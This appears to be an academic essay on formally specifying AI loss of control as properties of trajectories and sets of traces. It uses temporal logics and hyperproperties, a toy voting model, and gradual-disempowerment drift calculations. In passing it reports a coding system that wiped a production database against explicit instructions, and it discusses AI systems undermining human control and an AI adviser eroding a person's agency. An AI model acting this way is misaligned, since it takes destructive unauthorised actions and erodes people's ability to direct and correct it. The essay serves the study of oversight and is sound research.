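# Loss of control as a property of trajectories and sets of traces

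## Guaranteed-safe AI and what is meant by loss of control

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which the developers of an AI system supply a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world. Such a guarantee might rule out loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer direct the AI systems around them. The guarantees come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, where every condition must be stated exactly. The best-known definitions of loss of control come from policy documents and use ordinary prose. To guarantee that people will stay in control, someone has to turn that prose into a condition that can be used in a proof, and must first decide what kind of condition it is. It might hold or fail at a single moment, as a collision does, or it might depend on how that moment came about, what can still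 follow, or what would have happened had people chosen otherwise.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the approach and described its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guarantee, as they define it, needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world changes in response to the AI's actions and everything else. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of the AI are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on how far it does.

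One of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, shows how the parts fit together. The world model is a set of traffic scenarios, with descriptions of drivers, pedestrians, the road, the weather, the time of day and the car's other components. The specification is a "rulebook", a ranked set of rules about driving lawfully and not hurting anyone. The verifier returns either a proof that the car keeps the rules in all the scenarios or an upper limit on the probability that it breaks one. The guarantee holds only relative to the model, so the car also has monitors that check the model's assumptions during driving and hand over to a backup system if they no longer hold.

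Many of the first rules one would write for such a car concern single states. A state is the values of all the model's variables at one moment, and a collision is a state in which two bodies occupy the same place. To forbid collisions, one lists those states and proves that the car never enters any of them. Engineers routinely write specifications of this kind, for instance when they prove that a drone's controller keeps it inside a safe region.

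The formal definition in the paper's appendix is much wider. Let *S* be the set of world states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing its next action, given its past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set, and not always a single distribution, because the modeller may not know the odds. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this device for human beings in particular: the model lists the ways in which a person might behave, without ranking them, and the verifier has to check every one. A specification is then a function

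ψ : Π × *M* → [0, 1],

where Π is the set of all policies and *M* the set of all world models. The verifier computes or estimates the number ψ(π, *m*), and the AI system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a range fixed as permissible.

The function ψ takes a whole policy and a whole world model as inputs, which together with a starting state determine every possible run of the system. A list of forbidden states is only a function on *S* that marks each state as forbidden or allowed. ψ can represent such a list as a special case: if *B* is the set of bad states, one can set ψ(π, *m*) equal to 1 minus the highest probability, among those that *m* allows, of ever entering *B*. But ψ can also depend on the order of events or on a comparison between runs. Because *m* is defined for every state and action, ψ can even depend on the results of actions that π would never choose.

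Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications to use probabilistic temporal logics, which are formal languages for the order, timing and likelihood of events. They also allow causal counterfactual queries, about what would have happened under other circumstances, and hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of a system's traces, where a trace is one complete run. Reward functions, the usual way of telling an AI system what to aim for, typically cannot express any of these. They exclude only a score of the world with no upper limit, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have no reason to do more.

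Guaranteed-safe AI can therefore specify more than properties of individual states. It remains open which of these richer forms, if any, a specification against loss of control would need. The paper cites the permanent disempowerment of humanity among the fears that motivate it, but none of its eight worked examples, which range from code translation to stabilising the climate, includes a specification of human control.

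### Moments, durations and possible futures

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, is the closest thing to an agreed international reference. It describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) similarly describes systems coming to operate outside human control, but "with no clear path to regaining control".

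The European Union describes loss of control more loosely. Its Code of Practice lets AI companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must consider. It describes this as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording does not imply that the loss is permanent. The chapter also lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, but not as an essential one.

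Each of these sentences mixes several kinds of time. "Come to operate" and "losing" refer to a moment, or at least to a change with a before and an after. If the sentences described only that, a specification could name the bad condition and forbid it. *The Missing Boundary (2026)*, a paper on autonomous agents, does almost this. It formally defines a trajectory as showing loss of control if at some time *t* the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Although the definition refers to a trajectory, a single step is enough to meet it. This is a sensible test for an agent that deletes the wrong files, and an auditor can apply it from the logs.

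Other words refer to a stretch of time. "Operate" describes a continuing condition, and "reliably" describes a pattern over many attempts, since one instruction obeyed or ignored is poor evidence of reliability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* also uses "reliably", treating control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Casper and Mindermann include cases that more clearly unfold over time, in which people passively cede control, and in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. In these cases, no single transfer of influence has to be decisive. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such passive cases and limit their chapter on loss of control to AI systems that actively undermine control.

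The remaining words concern futures that may never happen. "Impossible" is a claim about everything people could try from now on, and "ability" is too, though less obviously. If nobody has tried to shut a model down for a year, the record of that year is not enough to determine whether anybody could have. The European phrase does not mention permanence, but it still depends on what would happen if people acted.

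The two clauses about regaining control also differ. "Extremely costly" allows that a way back exists, while "no clear path" depends on what people can see and would be satisfied even if a way back existed but nobody could find it. A specification writer would have to choose between three conditions: that some path exists, that some path exists below a given cost, or that people could discover one in time. These are different formulas, and a system could meet the first while failing the other two.

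The most careful comparison of the definitions comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies and tests advanced AI models. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, set the European wording beside that of the first International AI Safety Report, which had the same "no clear path" clause as the Singapore text. They give the case of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers it, because the users could not reliably direct the system. The other definition does not, because regaining control was simple. (Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include so small an event, given that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.)

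They propose classifying loss of control on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the "harm trajectory", both by stopping the AI from doing further damage and by halting the damaging process it has already begun. From 130 works they extracted 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to place on a graph. Deviation covers events that do little harm and are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control is grave and difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

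Persistence adds less about time than its name suggests. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again, so it measures whether a process can be halted, not whether its results can be undone. They had no separate data for persistence and used one estimate of economic damage per scenario for both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal, and the graph cannot show a condition that does little economic damage but lasts forever. They left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature. Yet they also call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost, especially in advance. If that is right, a search for the moment of loss may fail even with good instruments, because there may be no such moment.

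### A vote and a plan

A very small example lets us ask these questions exactly. Each year a community votes between two options, 0 and 1, and lives under a plan, which is also either 0 or 1. A state is a pair (*v*, *p*), where *v* is the year's vote and *p* is the year's plan. In the first year *p* = 1. Three systems differ only in the ballot and in where the next plan comes from.

| System | Options on the ballot | Next year's plan |
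|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | Equal to this year's vote |
| B | 0 and 1 | Whatever the AI picks, regardless of the vote |
| C | 1 only | Always 1 |

In the framework, a vote is free if the world model allows both outcomes and the verifier has to check both. Suppose the votes in A over four years are 1, 0, 0, 1. The plans for the first five years are then 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, since each plan after the first matches the previous year's vote. In B, the AI picks the plans, so the same votes can occur with any sequence of plans that starts with 1, including the sequence from A or five years of plan 1. In C, only one history is possible, in which the vote and the plan are both 1 every year.

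System A is surely under human control, even if the voters choose 1 for a century and the plan never changes. Most people would say that B is not, however often the AI's choice coincides with the vote. C is harder to classify, because the plan matches the vote every year and no voter's instruction is ignored, but the voters cannot choose the other option. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* defines control as the setting and getting of goals, which distinguishes the failure in B from the one in C. The voters in B set a goal but cannot affect whether they get it, while those in C get the only goal they are able to set.

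The other definitions do not consistently count B and C as loss of control. The European phrase fits B, where voters cannot direct the AI, but it fits C only if "direct" includes having an alternative to choose. Both systems may pass the test in *The Missing Boundary*, since an operator could have authorised the AI to choose the plans in B and somebody could have lawfully approved the ballot in C. Severity does not settle the matter either, because plan 1 may be excellent, in which case neither system does any measurable economic damage. Voters cannot regain control in B or C because no vote can ever change the plan, but one learns this from the systems' rules. A history in which both vote and plan are 1 every year is possible in all three systems, so someone who saw only that history could not tell which system had produced it.

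The thesis to be tested is that loss of control of this sort is a property of trajectories and of sets of traces. On this view, whether people are in control depends on the course of events, on the futures that remain open, or on how the outcome would have varied with their choices. If so, a specification that only lists forbidden states will either miss the loss of control or forbid systems that people do control. The pair (*v*, *p*) records little about a community, however, and a critic can reply that a state that also recorded who writes the ballot and what the AI responds to would be enough to distinguish A, B and C.

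## State predicates, trace properties and hyperproperties

A specification can concern a single state, a complete run, or the whole set of runs a system could produce. Computer scientists define each kind exactly, and the voting systems A, B and C are small enough to use in proving that the three kinds differ. In these proofs, a state is still only the pair (*v*, *p*), the year's vote and the year's plan.

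### One state and one trace

All the definitions start from a transition system. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) calls this a Kripke structure and defines it as a set of states, some of them initial, with a relation that lists which states can follow which and labels that record the basic facts true in each state. Every state needs at least one successor, so that a run can always continue. An AI's policy running in a world model yields a transition system if one records which next states are possible and drops their probabilities.

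Under its voting rules, A starts in (0, 1) or (1, 1) and can move from (*v*, *p*) to (0, *v*) or (1, *v*). B has the same starting states but can move from any state to any of the four. C has only the state (1, 1) and stays in it forever.

A state predicate is a condition that is true or false of a single state, so it defines a set of allowed states. It is an invariant of a system if it holds in every state the system can reach. System A can reach all four states, because a first vote for 0 leads to (0, 0) or (1, 0) and the other two are starting states. B can also reach all four. Whether a predicate is an invariant depends only on which states are reachable, so A and B have the same invariants. Of the 16 state predicates on four states, only the one that allows every state is an invariant of either system.

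Yet only in A does the plan follow the vote. To express that, one has to look at two successive years, and so at a trace. A trace is an infinite sequence of states, and if a run stops, one repeats its last state forever. A trace property is a set *P* of traces, the acceptable ones. A system whose set of traces is *T* has the property if each of its traces is acceptable:

*T* ⊆ *P*.

The definition comes from Clarkson and Schneider (2009). *Hyperproperties* gives as its first example a rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read a file. Either action is allowed on its own, so whether a program violates the rule depends on the order of its actions.

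Now let *P* be the set of traces in which each year's plan, after the first, equals the previous year's vote. Every trace of A is in *P*. B has a trace that begins (0, 1), (0, 1), in which people vote for 0 and get plan 1, so B does not have the property. A trace property therefore distinguishes two systems that no state predicate can. (If each state also stored the previous year's vote, the same rule would become a state predicate. This is the critic's reply in its simplest form.)

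### Always, eventually and until

Engineers usually write trace properties in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. If φ and ψ are conditions, then

- G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later moment;
- F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later moment;
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it;
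- X φ ("next") means that φ holds one step later.

Let *v* be the condition that the vote is 1, and *p* the condition that the plan is 1. The rule that distinguishes A from B is then G (*v* ↔ X *p*). *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from robotics, such as a robot that must eventually visit each room with a window. It also describes a very common pattern, G (*P* → F *Q*), in which every event of type *P* eventually leads to one of type *Q*. An invariant is G applied to a state predicate, so every invariant is also a trace property.

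Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, divided trace properties by how a system can violate them. A safety property rules out some "bad thing": *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into *P*. The rule G (*v* ↔ X *p*) is a safety property because once a plan differs from the previous vote, nothing later can make the trace satisfy the rule. A liveness property requires some "good thing": *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace has a continuation that puts it in *P*. The formula F ¬*p*, which means that plan 0 comes into force at some time, is a liveness property because plan 0 can still follow any finite number of years of plan 1.

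The difference between safety and liveness matters for any promise about control. "People will eventually regain control" is a liveness property, so even a century without control would not violate it. Adding a deadline, such as five years, makes it a safety property, because any violation is certain by the end of the fifth year. A safety property needs an identifiable point at which the violation has occurred, and Stix and colleagues suspected that loss of control may have no such point. If they are right, no safety property exactly matches the absence of loss of control, and whoever writes one has to choose which point counts as a violation.

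Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but an elementary argument also works. Given a trace property *P*, let *K* be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in *P*. *K* is a safety property, because a trace outside *K* has a beginning with no continuation in *P*, and every other trace with that beginning is then outside *K* too. Let *L* be the set of traces that are either in *P* or outside *K*. Both sets contain *P*, and a trace in both must be in *P*, so *K* ∩ *L* = *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in *L*. If the finite trace has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, all its continuations are outside *K* and therefore in *L*.

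Alpern and Schneider's example of a mixed property is "until". In the voting systems, *p* U ¬*v* means that the plan stays at 1 until someone votes for 0, and that someone eventually does. The safety part is that the plan never becomes 0 before someone has voted for 0. This holds in A but fails in B, where the AI can switch plans without a vote. The liveness part is that someone eventually votes for 0. This fails even in A, where people may be content with plan 1 forever. People who are content with the plan have not lost control, so a specification of control should keep the safety part and drop the liveness part. Logicians write the result as *p* W ¬*v*, where W stands for "weak until".

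### What no trace property can express

The rule G (*v* ↔ X *p*) also holds in C, where vote and plan are always 1. But the people in C could never have obtained plan 0, while the people in A could. No trace property can express that ability.

To prove it, write *T*(A) and *T*(C) for the sets of traces of A and C. *T*(C) contains only the trace that stays in (1, 1) forever. Voters in A produce the same trace if they choose 1 every year, so *T*(C) ⊆ *T*(A). Suppose some trace property *P* expressed the ability, so that a system had *P* exactly when its people could obtain plan 0. A has the ability, so *T*(A) ⊆ *P*. Then *T*(C) ⊆ *P*, so C would have the ability too, which is false.

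The argument uses almost nothing specific to voting. Removing traces from a system preserves every trace property the system satisfies. It can still eliminate an ability, because an ability depends on traces that people could have brought about but perhaps never did.

F ¬*p* is too strong a substitute because it requires plan 0 to arrive in every trace, and A fails it if the voters keep choosing 1. Clarkson and Schneider describe the same difficulty for programs. No trace property is equivalent to the condition that some run terminates, though not all need to, and the nearest approximation requires every run to terminate. State predicates are also inadequate. "The plan is 1" distinguishes C from A because it is an invariant only of C, but as a specification it would accept C and reject A.

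The missing condition belongs to the set of traces as a whole. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set **H** of sets of traces, which one can read as a list of the acceptable systems. A system with trace set *T* has the hyperproperty if

*T* ∈ **H**.

Let **H** contain every set of traces in which at least one trace has plan 0 at some time. *T*(A) and *T*(B) are in **H**, but *T*(C) is not. *T*(B) is in **H** because the AI may happen to pick 0, so membership in **H** does not show that people could obtain plan 0. Only A satisfies both **H** and the rule that the plan follows the vote.

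Hyperproperties include trace properties as a special case, since a system satisfies a trace property *P* exactly when it satisfies the hyperproperty that contains all subsets of *P*. But there are far more hyperproperties than trace properties. If only three traces were conceivable, there would be 8 trace properties and 256 hyperproperties. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, requiring an online service to have a mean response time of at most one second in each run is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all runs to be at most one second is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are.

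Every yes-or-no condition on a set of traces counts as a hyperproperty, so calling loss of control a hyperproperty conveys little by itself. The informative claim is that no trace property is enough to express it, and one has to prove this separately for each kind of loss.

### Safety and liveness for sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider extended the distinction between safety and liveness to hyperproperties. They imagine an observer who repeatedly runs a system for a while and restarts it, collecting a finite set of finite traces. If a system violates a safety hyperproperty, some such set shows the violation, and no further running or restarting can undo it. The observer can never rule out a system for violating a liveness hyperproperty, because any set of traces collected this way could have come from some system that satisfies it. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty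 and a liveness hyperproperty.

A hyperproperty is *k*-safety if *k* finite traces always suffice to show a violation. Ordinary safety properties are the case *k* = 1. For larger *k*, Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system may output a share during a run, but it must never output all *k* shares across its runs. Each run may reveal only one share, so it can take *k* runs to show a violation, and none of them has to look suspicious on its own.

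They also proved that *k*-safety reduces to ordinary safety. The construction, called self-composition, treats *k* copies of the system running side by side as a single system. For instance, two copies of A form a system with states (*v*, *p*, *v*′, *p*′), and a comparison between two traces of A becomes a condition on one trace of the combined system.

The possibility of plan 0 is a liveness hyperproperty because, whatever finite histories an observer has collected, the system might have another trace in which plan 0 arrives. It cannot be a safety hyperproperty, because those, like trace properties, still hold when traces are removed, since any violation in the smaller set would also be in the larger one. The proof about A and C therefore excludes both trace properties and every requirement whose violation can be established by any finite set of finite histories.

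### Formulas that compare traces

LTL describes one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extended it to HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several traces by name. A formula begins with quantifiers, where ∀π means "for every trace π of the system" and ∃π means "there is a trace π of the system". The rest is an ordinary LTL formula in which each basic fact is labelled with the trace it is about, so *p*(π) means that *p* holds on π. The temporal operators move along all the named traces in step. The possibility of plan 0 is written ∃π. F ¬*p*(π).

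The standard example is observational determinism, a condition from computer security. A program handles secret and public data, and people who see only the public part should learn nothing about the secrets. For a public input *l* and a public output *o*, Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as

∀π. ∀π′. (*l*(π) ↔ *l*(π′)) → G (*o*(π) ↔ *o*(π′)).

In words, any two traces that start with the same public input must have the same public output at every moment. A program that copies a secret into its public output violates this, since two runs with the same public input and different secrets produce different outputs. Clarkson and colleagues also give a program that satisfies the condition and can still leak. It counts a secret number down to zero, so anyone who can time the run learns roughly how large the number was. The condition misses this leak because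 it compares only what the traces record, and these traces don't record running time.

Hsu and colleagues use a version for inputs that keep arriving, in which the outputs have to agree for as long as the inputs do. With votes as inputs and plans as outputs it becomes

∀π. ∀π′. (*p*(π) ↔ *p*(π′)) W ¬(*v*(π) ↔ *v*(π′)).

This holds in A, where the votes fix the plans. It fails in B, as two short histories show: (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 1), (1, 0). The votes are the same, but the second year's plans differ. Neither history violates the condition alone, since each could come from a system in which the votes determine the plan in some way. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, call such a pair a bad prefix, and they build automata that recognise violations of a *k*-safety hyperproperty by reading all *k* traces at once. The condition also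 holds in C, but only because C has no second trace to compare with the first. A formula that excludes C needs an existential quantifier. Some security conditions, such as noninference, combine universal and existential quantifiers.

Hyperproperties are not peculiar to security. Anyone who has used a route planner has relied on one, since a route is shortest only by comparison with the alternatives. Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019), in *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, point out that LTL can require a robot to reach its goal but cannot require it to get there in the shortest time. In HyperLTL, with *g* for "at the goal", one can write

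∃π. ∀π′. ¬*g*(π′) U *g*(π),

which means that some route π reaches the goal and no route π′ gets there earlier. Suppose a robot's route takes ten minutes and is the shortest while a bridge is closed. When the bridge opens and a six-minute route becomes possible, the old route stops being the shortest, although nothing along it has changed.

The formula is true of any map on which the goal is reachable, so it is useful in practice for finding π, because a solver that confirms the formula can return the route. Judging a route that the robot has already chosen requires comparing it with routes the robot will not take. Hsu and colleagues allow for this by letting each quantifier range over a different system, for example one over the robot's own behaviour and another over everything the map permits. The specification function ψ in guaranteed-safe AI also allows this comparison, since it takes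 the whole world model as an input. Wang and colleagues treat the robustness and privacy of a robot's plan similarly, and *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) does so for explainability.

HyperLTL cannot express some hyperproperties, such as promptness, which requires something to happen on every trace by a single shared deadline. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics*, express promptness in a stronger logic that can also quantify over basic facts, which lets a formula mark the deadline. A guarantee that people could regain control within some fixed time, the same in all circumstances, would be a promptness property. Without the shared deadline, people might eventually regain control on every trace, but with no upper limit on how long they could wait across traces.

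### The tree of possible futures

"A way back always exists" concerns what could still happen at each point along a trace, not just what does happen. The possible futures from a state form a tree, which branches wherever more than one next state is possible, and a condition on that tree is a branching-time property. Computation tree logic (CTL) expresses such conditions by attaching a path quantifier, either A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here"), to each temporal operator. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can always reach a room D. In CTL this is AG EF *D*, which means that at every point on every path, some continuation leads to D. No LTL formula is equivalent, though LTL can express some properties that CTL cannot, such as that the robot eventually arrives at D and stays there. A larger logic, CTL\*, includes both.

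For the voting systems, the corresponding formula is AG EF ¬*p*, meaning that plan 0 always remains reachable. It holds in A and fails in C. It also holds in B, where reaching plan 0 depends on the AI's choice, because E does not distinguish between what people could do and what the AI could do. The formula is stronger than the hyperproperty ∃π. F ¬*p*(π), which requires only that plan 0 be possible from the start. A variant of A that offers both options in the first year and only option 1 afterwards satisfies the hyperproperty but not the formula, because some trace contains plan 0, but a first vote for 1 makes plan 0 permanently unreachable.

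Branching-time properties and hyperproperties can both depend on traces that never occur, so neither kind reduces to trace properties. Clarkson and colleagues show that CTL\* cannot compare two paths, because a path quantifier directly inside another replaces the path under discussion, and the rest of the formula can no longer refer to the outer path. HyperLTL can refer to every quantified trace by name, but all its quantifiers come at the start of the formula, so it cannot introduce a new alternative later in a run. HyperCTL\*, defined in the same paper, allows both. Coenen and colleagues treat the distinction between linear and branching time as independent of the distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties.

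| | One trace or path at a time | Several, compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Linear time | LTL: the next plan always equals this year's vote | HyperLTL: the plans agree for as long as the votes do |
| Branching time | CTL\*: plan 0 always remains reachable | HyperCTL\*: after one step, all ways of continuing look alike to an observer |

Whether a set of traces determines the tree depends on what the traces record. Suppose that in two systems the plan is 1 for two years and from the third year on is either always 0 or always 1. In one system, the AI privately commits to one of these futures during the first year; in the other, it decides at the end of the second. Both systems have the same two possible public traces, so no HyperLTL formula about the plans can distinguish them. But during the second year, both futures are still open in the system that decides late, while only one is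 open in the other. The branching-time formula AX EF ¬*p*, which means that plan 0 is still reachable after every possible first step, therefore holds only in the system that decides late.

If the states also recorded the AI's private commitment, the two sets of traces would differ, and a hyperproperty could distinguish the systems. More generally, Clarkson and Schneider put enough information into each state for the traces to preserve the branching structure, so that hyperproperties also cover branching-time properties.

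## Gradual disempowerment: many small steps that each pass the test

In systems B and C, the voters lack control from the first year. In gradual disempowerment, people start with real influence over the economy, culture and the state, and lose it through many small steps, none of which has to be an attack or even a mistake. Whether a specification detects the loss depends on how much of the past it covers.

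### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why large institutions do roughly what people want. They answer that people control institutions deliberately, through means such as voting, strikes and consumer choice, and that institutions need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and grant them rights. Even a dictator depends on security forces who might refuse an order. Ideas need human minds to spread, so a culture that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

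AI that can replace human labour and judgement reduces institutions' need for people. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may gain an edge, and its competitors then have to follow. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, much as states funded by oil revenue do now. Institutions can gradually become less responsive to what people want even if every AI system carries out its task as requested.

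Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use one institution to repair another, the repair can simply move the problem. If the state supports everyone whose job has gone, people come to depend on it for their income just as it stops relying on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, not on a measured rate of decline.

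In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. They may live well on investments or a basic income as labour's share of GDP approaches zero. Crime falls, public services improve and the economy grows quickly, but more and more of its activity serves purposes unrelated to people.

Suppose a specification requires incomes above one threshold and crime below another. This state predicate could remain true in every year of the decline, up to the point where machines make every important decision. That is an argument against measuring only welfare, but not yet against state predicates. A specification writer can respond by measuring influence itself, for example through labour's share of GDP, which is also a fact about a single state.

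### Losing 1 percent a year

Let *h*(*t*) be the share of important decisions that people effectively determine in year *t*, and suppose for now that someone can measure it. A regulator allows influence to fall by at most 1 percent of its current value each year:

*h*(*t* + 1) ≥ 0.99 *h*(*t*).

Start at 60 percent, borrowing the figure for labour's share. If influence falls as fast as the rule permits, every year passes the check, and after a century

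*h*(100) = 60 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22.

After 69 years, half the original influence is gone. The fall is 0.6 percentage points in the first year and about 0.2 in the last, so comparing one year with the next shows very little change. The regulator's rule is already a trace property, since it relates two successive states. It is weak because each year's loss lowers the baseline for the next.

The same problem arises when developers repeatedly update an AI model. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) considers a series of updates, each with a declared scope and a certified limit on how often the model's decisions change outside that scope. Together, the certificates guarantee only that the total drift from the first model to the last is at most the sum of these limits. With a limit of 1 percent per update, the sum reaches 100 percent after about 100 updates, and the guarantee no longer rules out any amount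 of drift.

The missing requirement has to refer further back. A cumulative bound limits the total decline since the start to a fraction *d*. For every year *t*,

*h*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *d*) *h*(0).

A window bound limits the decline within any period of *w* years. For all years *s* and *t* with *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *s* + *w*,

*h*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *d*) *h*(*s*).

Both bounds are safety properties, because a finite stretch of history is enough to prove a violation. A cumulative bound of 10 percent stops the steady drift in year 11, when influence drops below 54. A window bound of 5 percent in any ten years stops it in year 6. But a window bound only slows the decline, since people can lose another 5 percent every following decade.

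| Requirement, starting from 60 | Lowest possible share after 100 years | Fall from 60 to 55 in one year |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 percent below the previous year | 22 | Forbidden |
| At most 5 percent lower within any ten years | 36 | Forbidden |
| Never more than 10 percent below the start | 54 | Allowed |
| Never below 30 | 30 | Allowed |

The last row is a floor, which is a state predicate. If every run starts at 60, the cumulative bound in the row above is equivalent to a floor of 54. This equivalence fails when the world model allows several starting points. A share of 45 violates the 10 percent bound in a run that began at 60 but not in one that began at 40, so no condition on the current share alone can express the bound.

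The window bound differs from every floor, even when the starting point is fixed. A steady decline from 60 to 50 over fifty years satisfies the bound, but the same decline in one year does not. Any condition on the current share that accepts the slow decline must accept every value from 60 to 50, so it also accepts the fast decline.

A floor has a clear advantage over a cumulative bound if people have already lost much of their influence when the guarantee begins, because the bound measures decline from that reduced level and the floor does not. A careful specification might therefore include both. Neither requires comparing traces, so limiting the decline of an agreed measure requires at most a trace property, not a hyperproperty.

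Yearly checks can still enforce a cumulative bound if they keep track of past losses. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety mechanism for a learned controller. At each step, it divides the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left and replaces any action that would use more than that share. Under this rule, a budget of 6 points of lost influence over 100 years would allow a loss of 0.06 points in the first year. If people lost 3 points in the first decade, the allowance would drop to about 0.03 points a year.

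A society has no final year, so it can't divide a total allowance equally among its years. It could instead use allowances that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, for instance in proportion to 1/*t*² in year *t*. *Where Did the Update Go?* spreads its total probability of error over an unlimited number of updates in this way.

### Influence on paper and influence given away

All these bounds assume that *h* measures the right thing. Kulveit and colleagues describe countries where people still vote and politicians still sign laws, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on which ones to pass and carry them out. A count of votes or signatures would show full human control. In System B, the extreme case, people cast every ballot but no ballot has any effect.

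Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures that could give early warning: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that people create. Most of these measures show who takes part, but not whether different choices by people would have changed the outcome, which is what effective influence means.

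*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer by using a number from 0 to 1 to represent people's practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. But a single number doesn't specify whose influence is included, so it could stay constant while a hundred officials gained the influence that a hundred million citizens lost. A low value at one time also doesn't establish that the loss is permanent, because people may still have a realistic way to regain their influence.

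Even a perfect measure of influence would not distinguish erosion from delegation that people want. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use a chatbot, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and neither is losing the ability to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. The line between the two is politically contested. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic favour handing authority to superintelligent systems in many cases. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected government by AI and distinguished it from AI that completes a task.

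A specification could try to separate the two by requiring consent, so that influence may not fall until people have voted for the transfer. This is a trace property of the same form as the rule that the plan stays at 1 until someone votes for 0. But it can fail in the same way as the yearly check. If 100 annual referendums each approve a 1 percent loss of influence, the voters have consented to every step but have never voted on whether influence should fall from 60 to 22.

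A periodic vote on the whole change since the start would be better, but it would work less well over time, because by the later votes people may rely on AI systems to tell them what has changed and whether to object.

### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this kind of reliance for one person and an AI adviser that can only send messages. Let ε(*t*) be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round *t*. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to

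ε(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) ε(*t*) + η (1 − ε(*t*)),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. If δ is 0 and η is always 0.01, the part of their behaviour that the person still decides, 1 − ε, shrinks by 1 percent of its current value each round. This is the drift calculation again, and after 100 rounds about 37 percent is left.

Oberman examines a safeguard that lets each message shift the person's behaviour in the current round by at most the current value of ε. Every possible message passes. If ε is a fifth, for example, the person follows advice a fifth of the time, so no message can change their behaviour more often than that. The check is therefore weaker than the regulator's 1 percent rule, which at least rejects large falls. Messages can keep passing it indefinitely while ε climbs towards 1.

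His disempowerment index uses a fixed baseline instead. In words,

Dis(*t*) = what the initial person could have attained alone − what they can expect to attain from round *t* onward.

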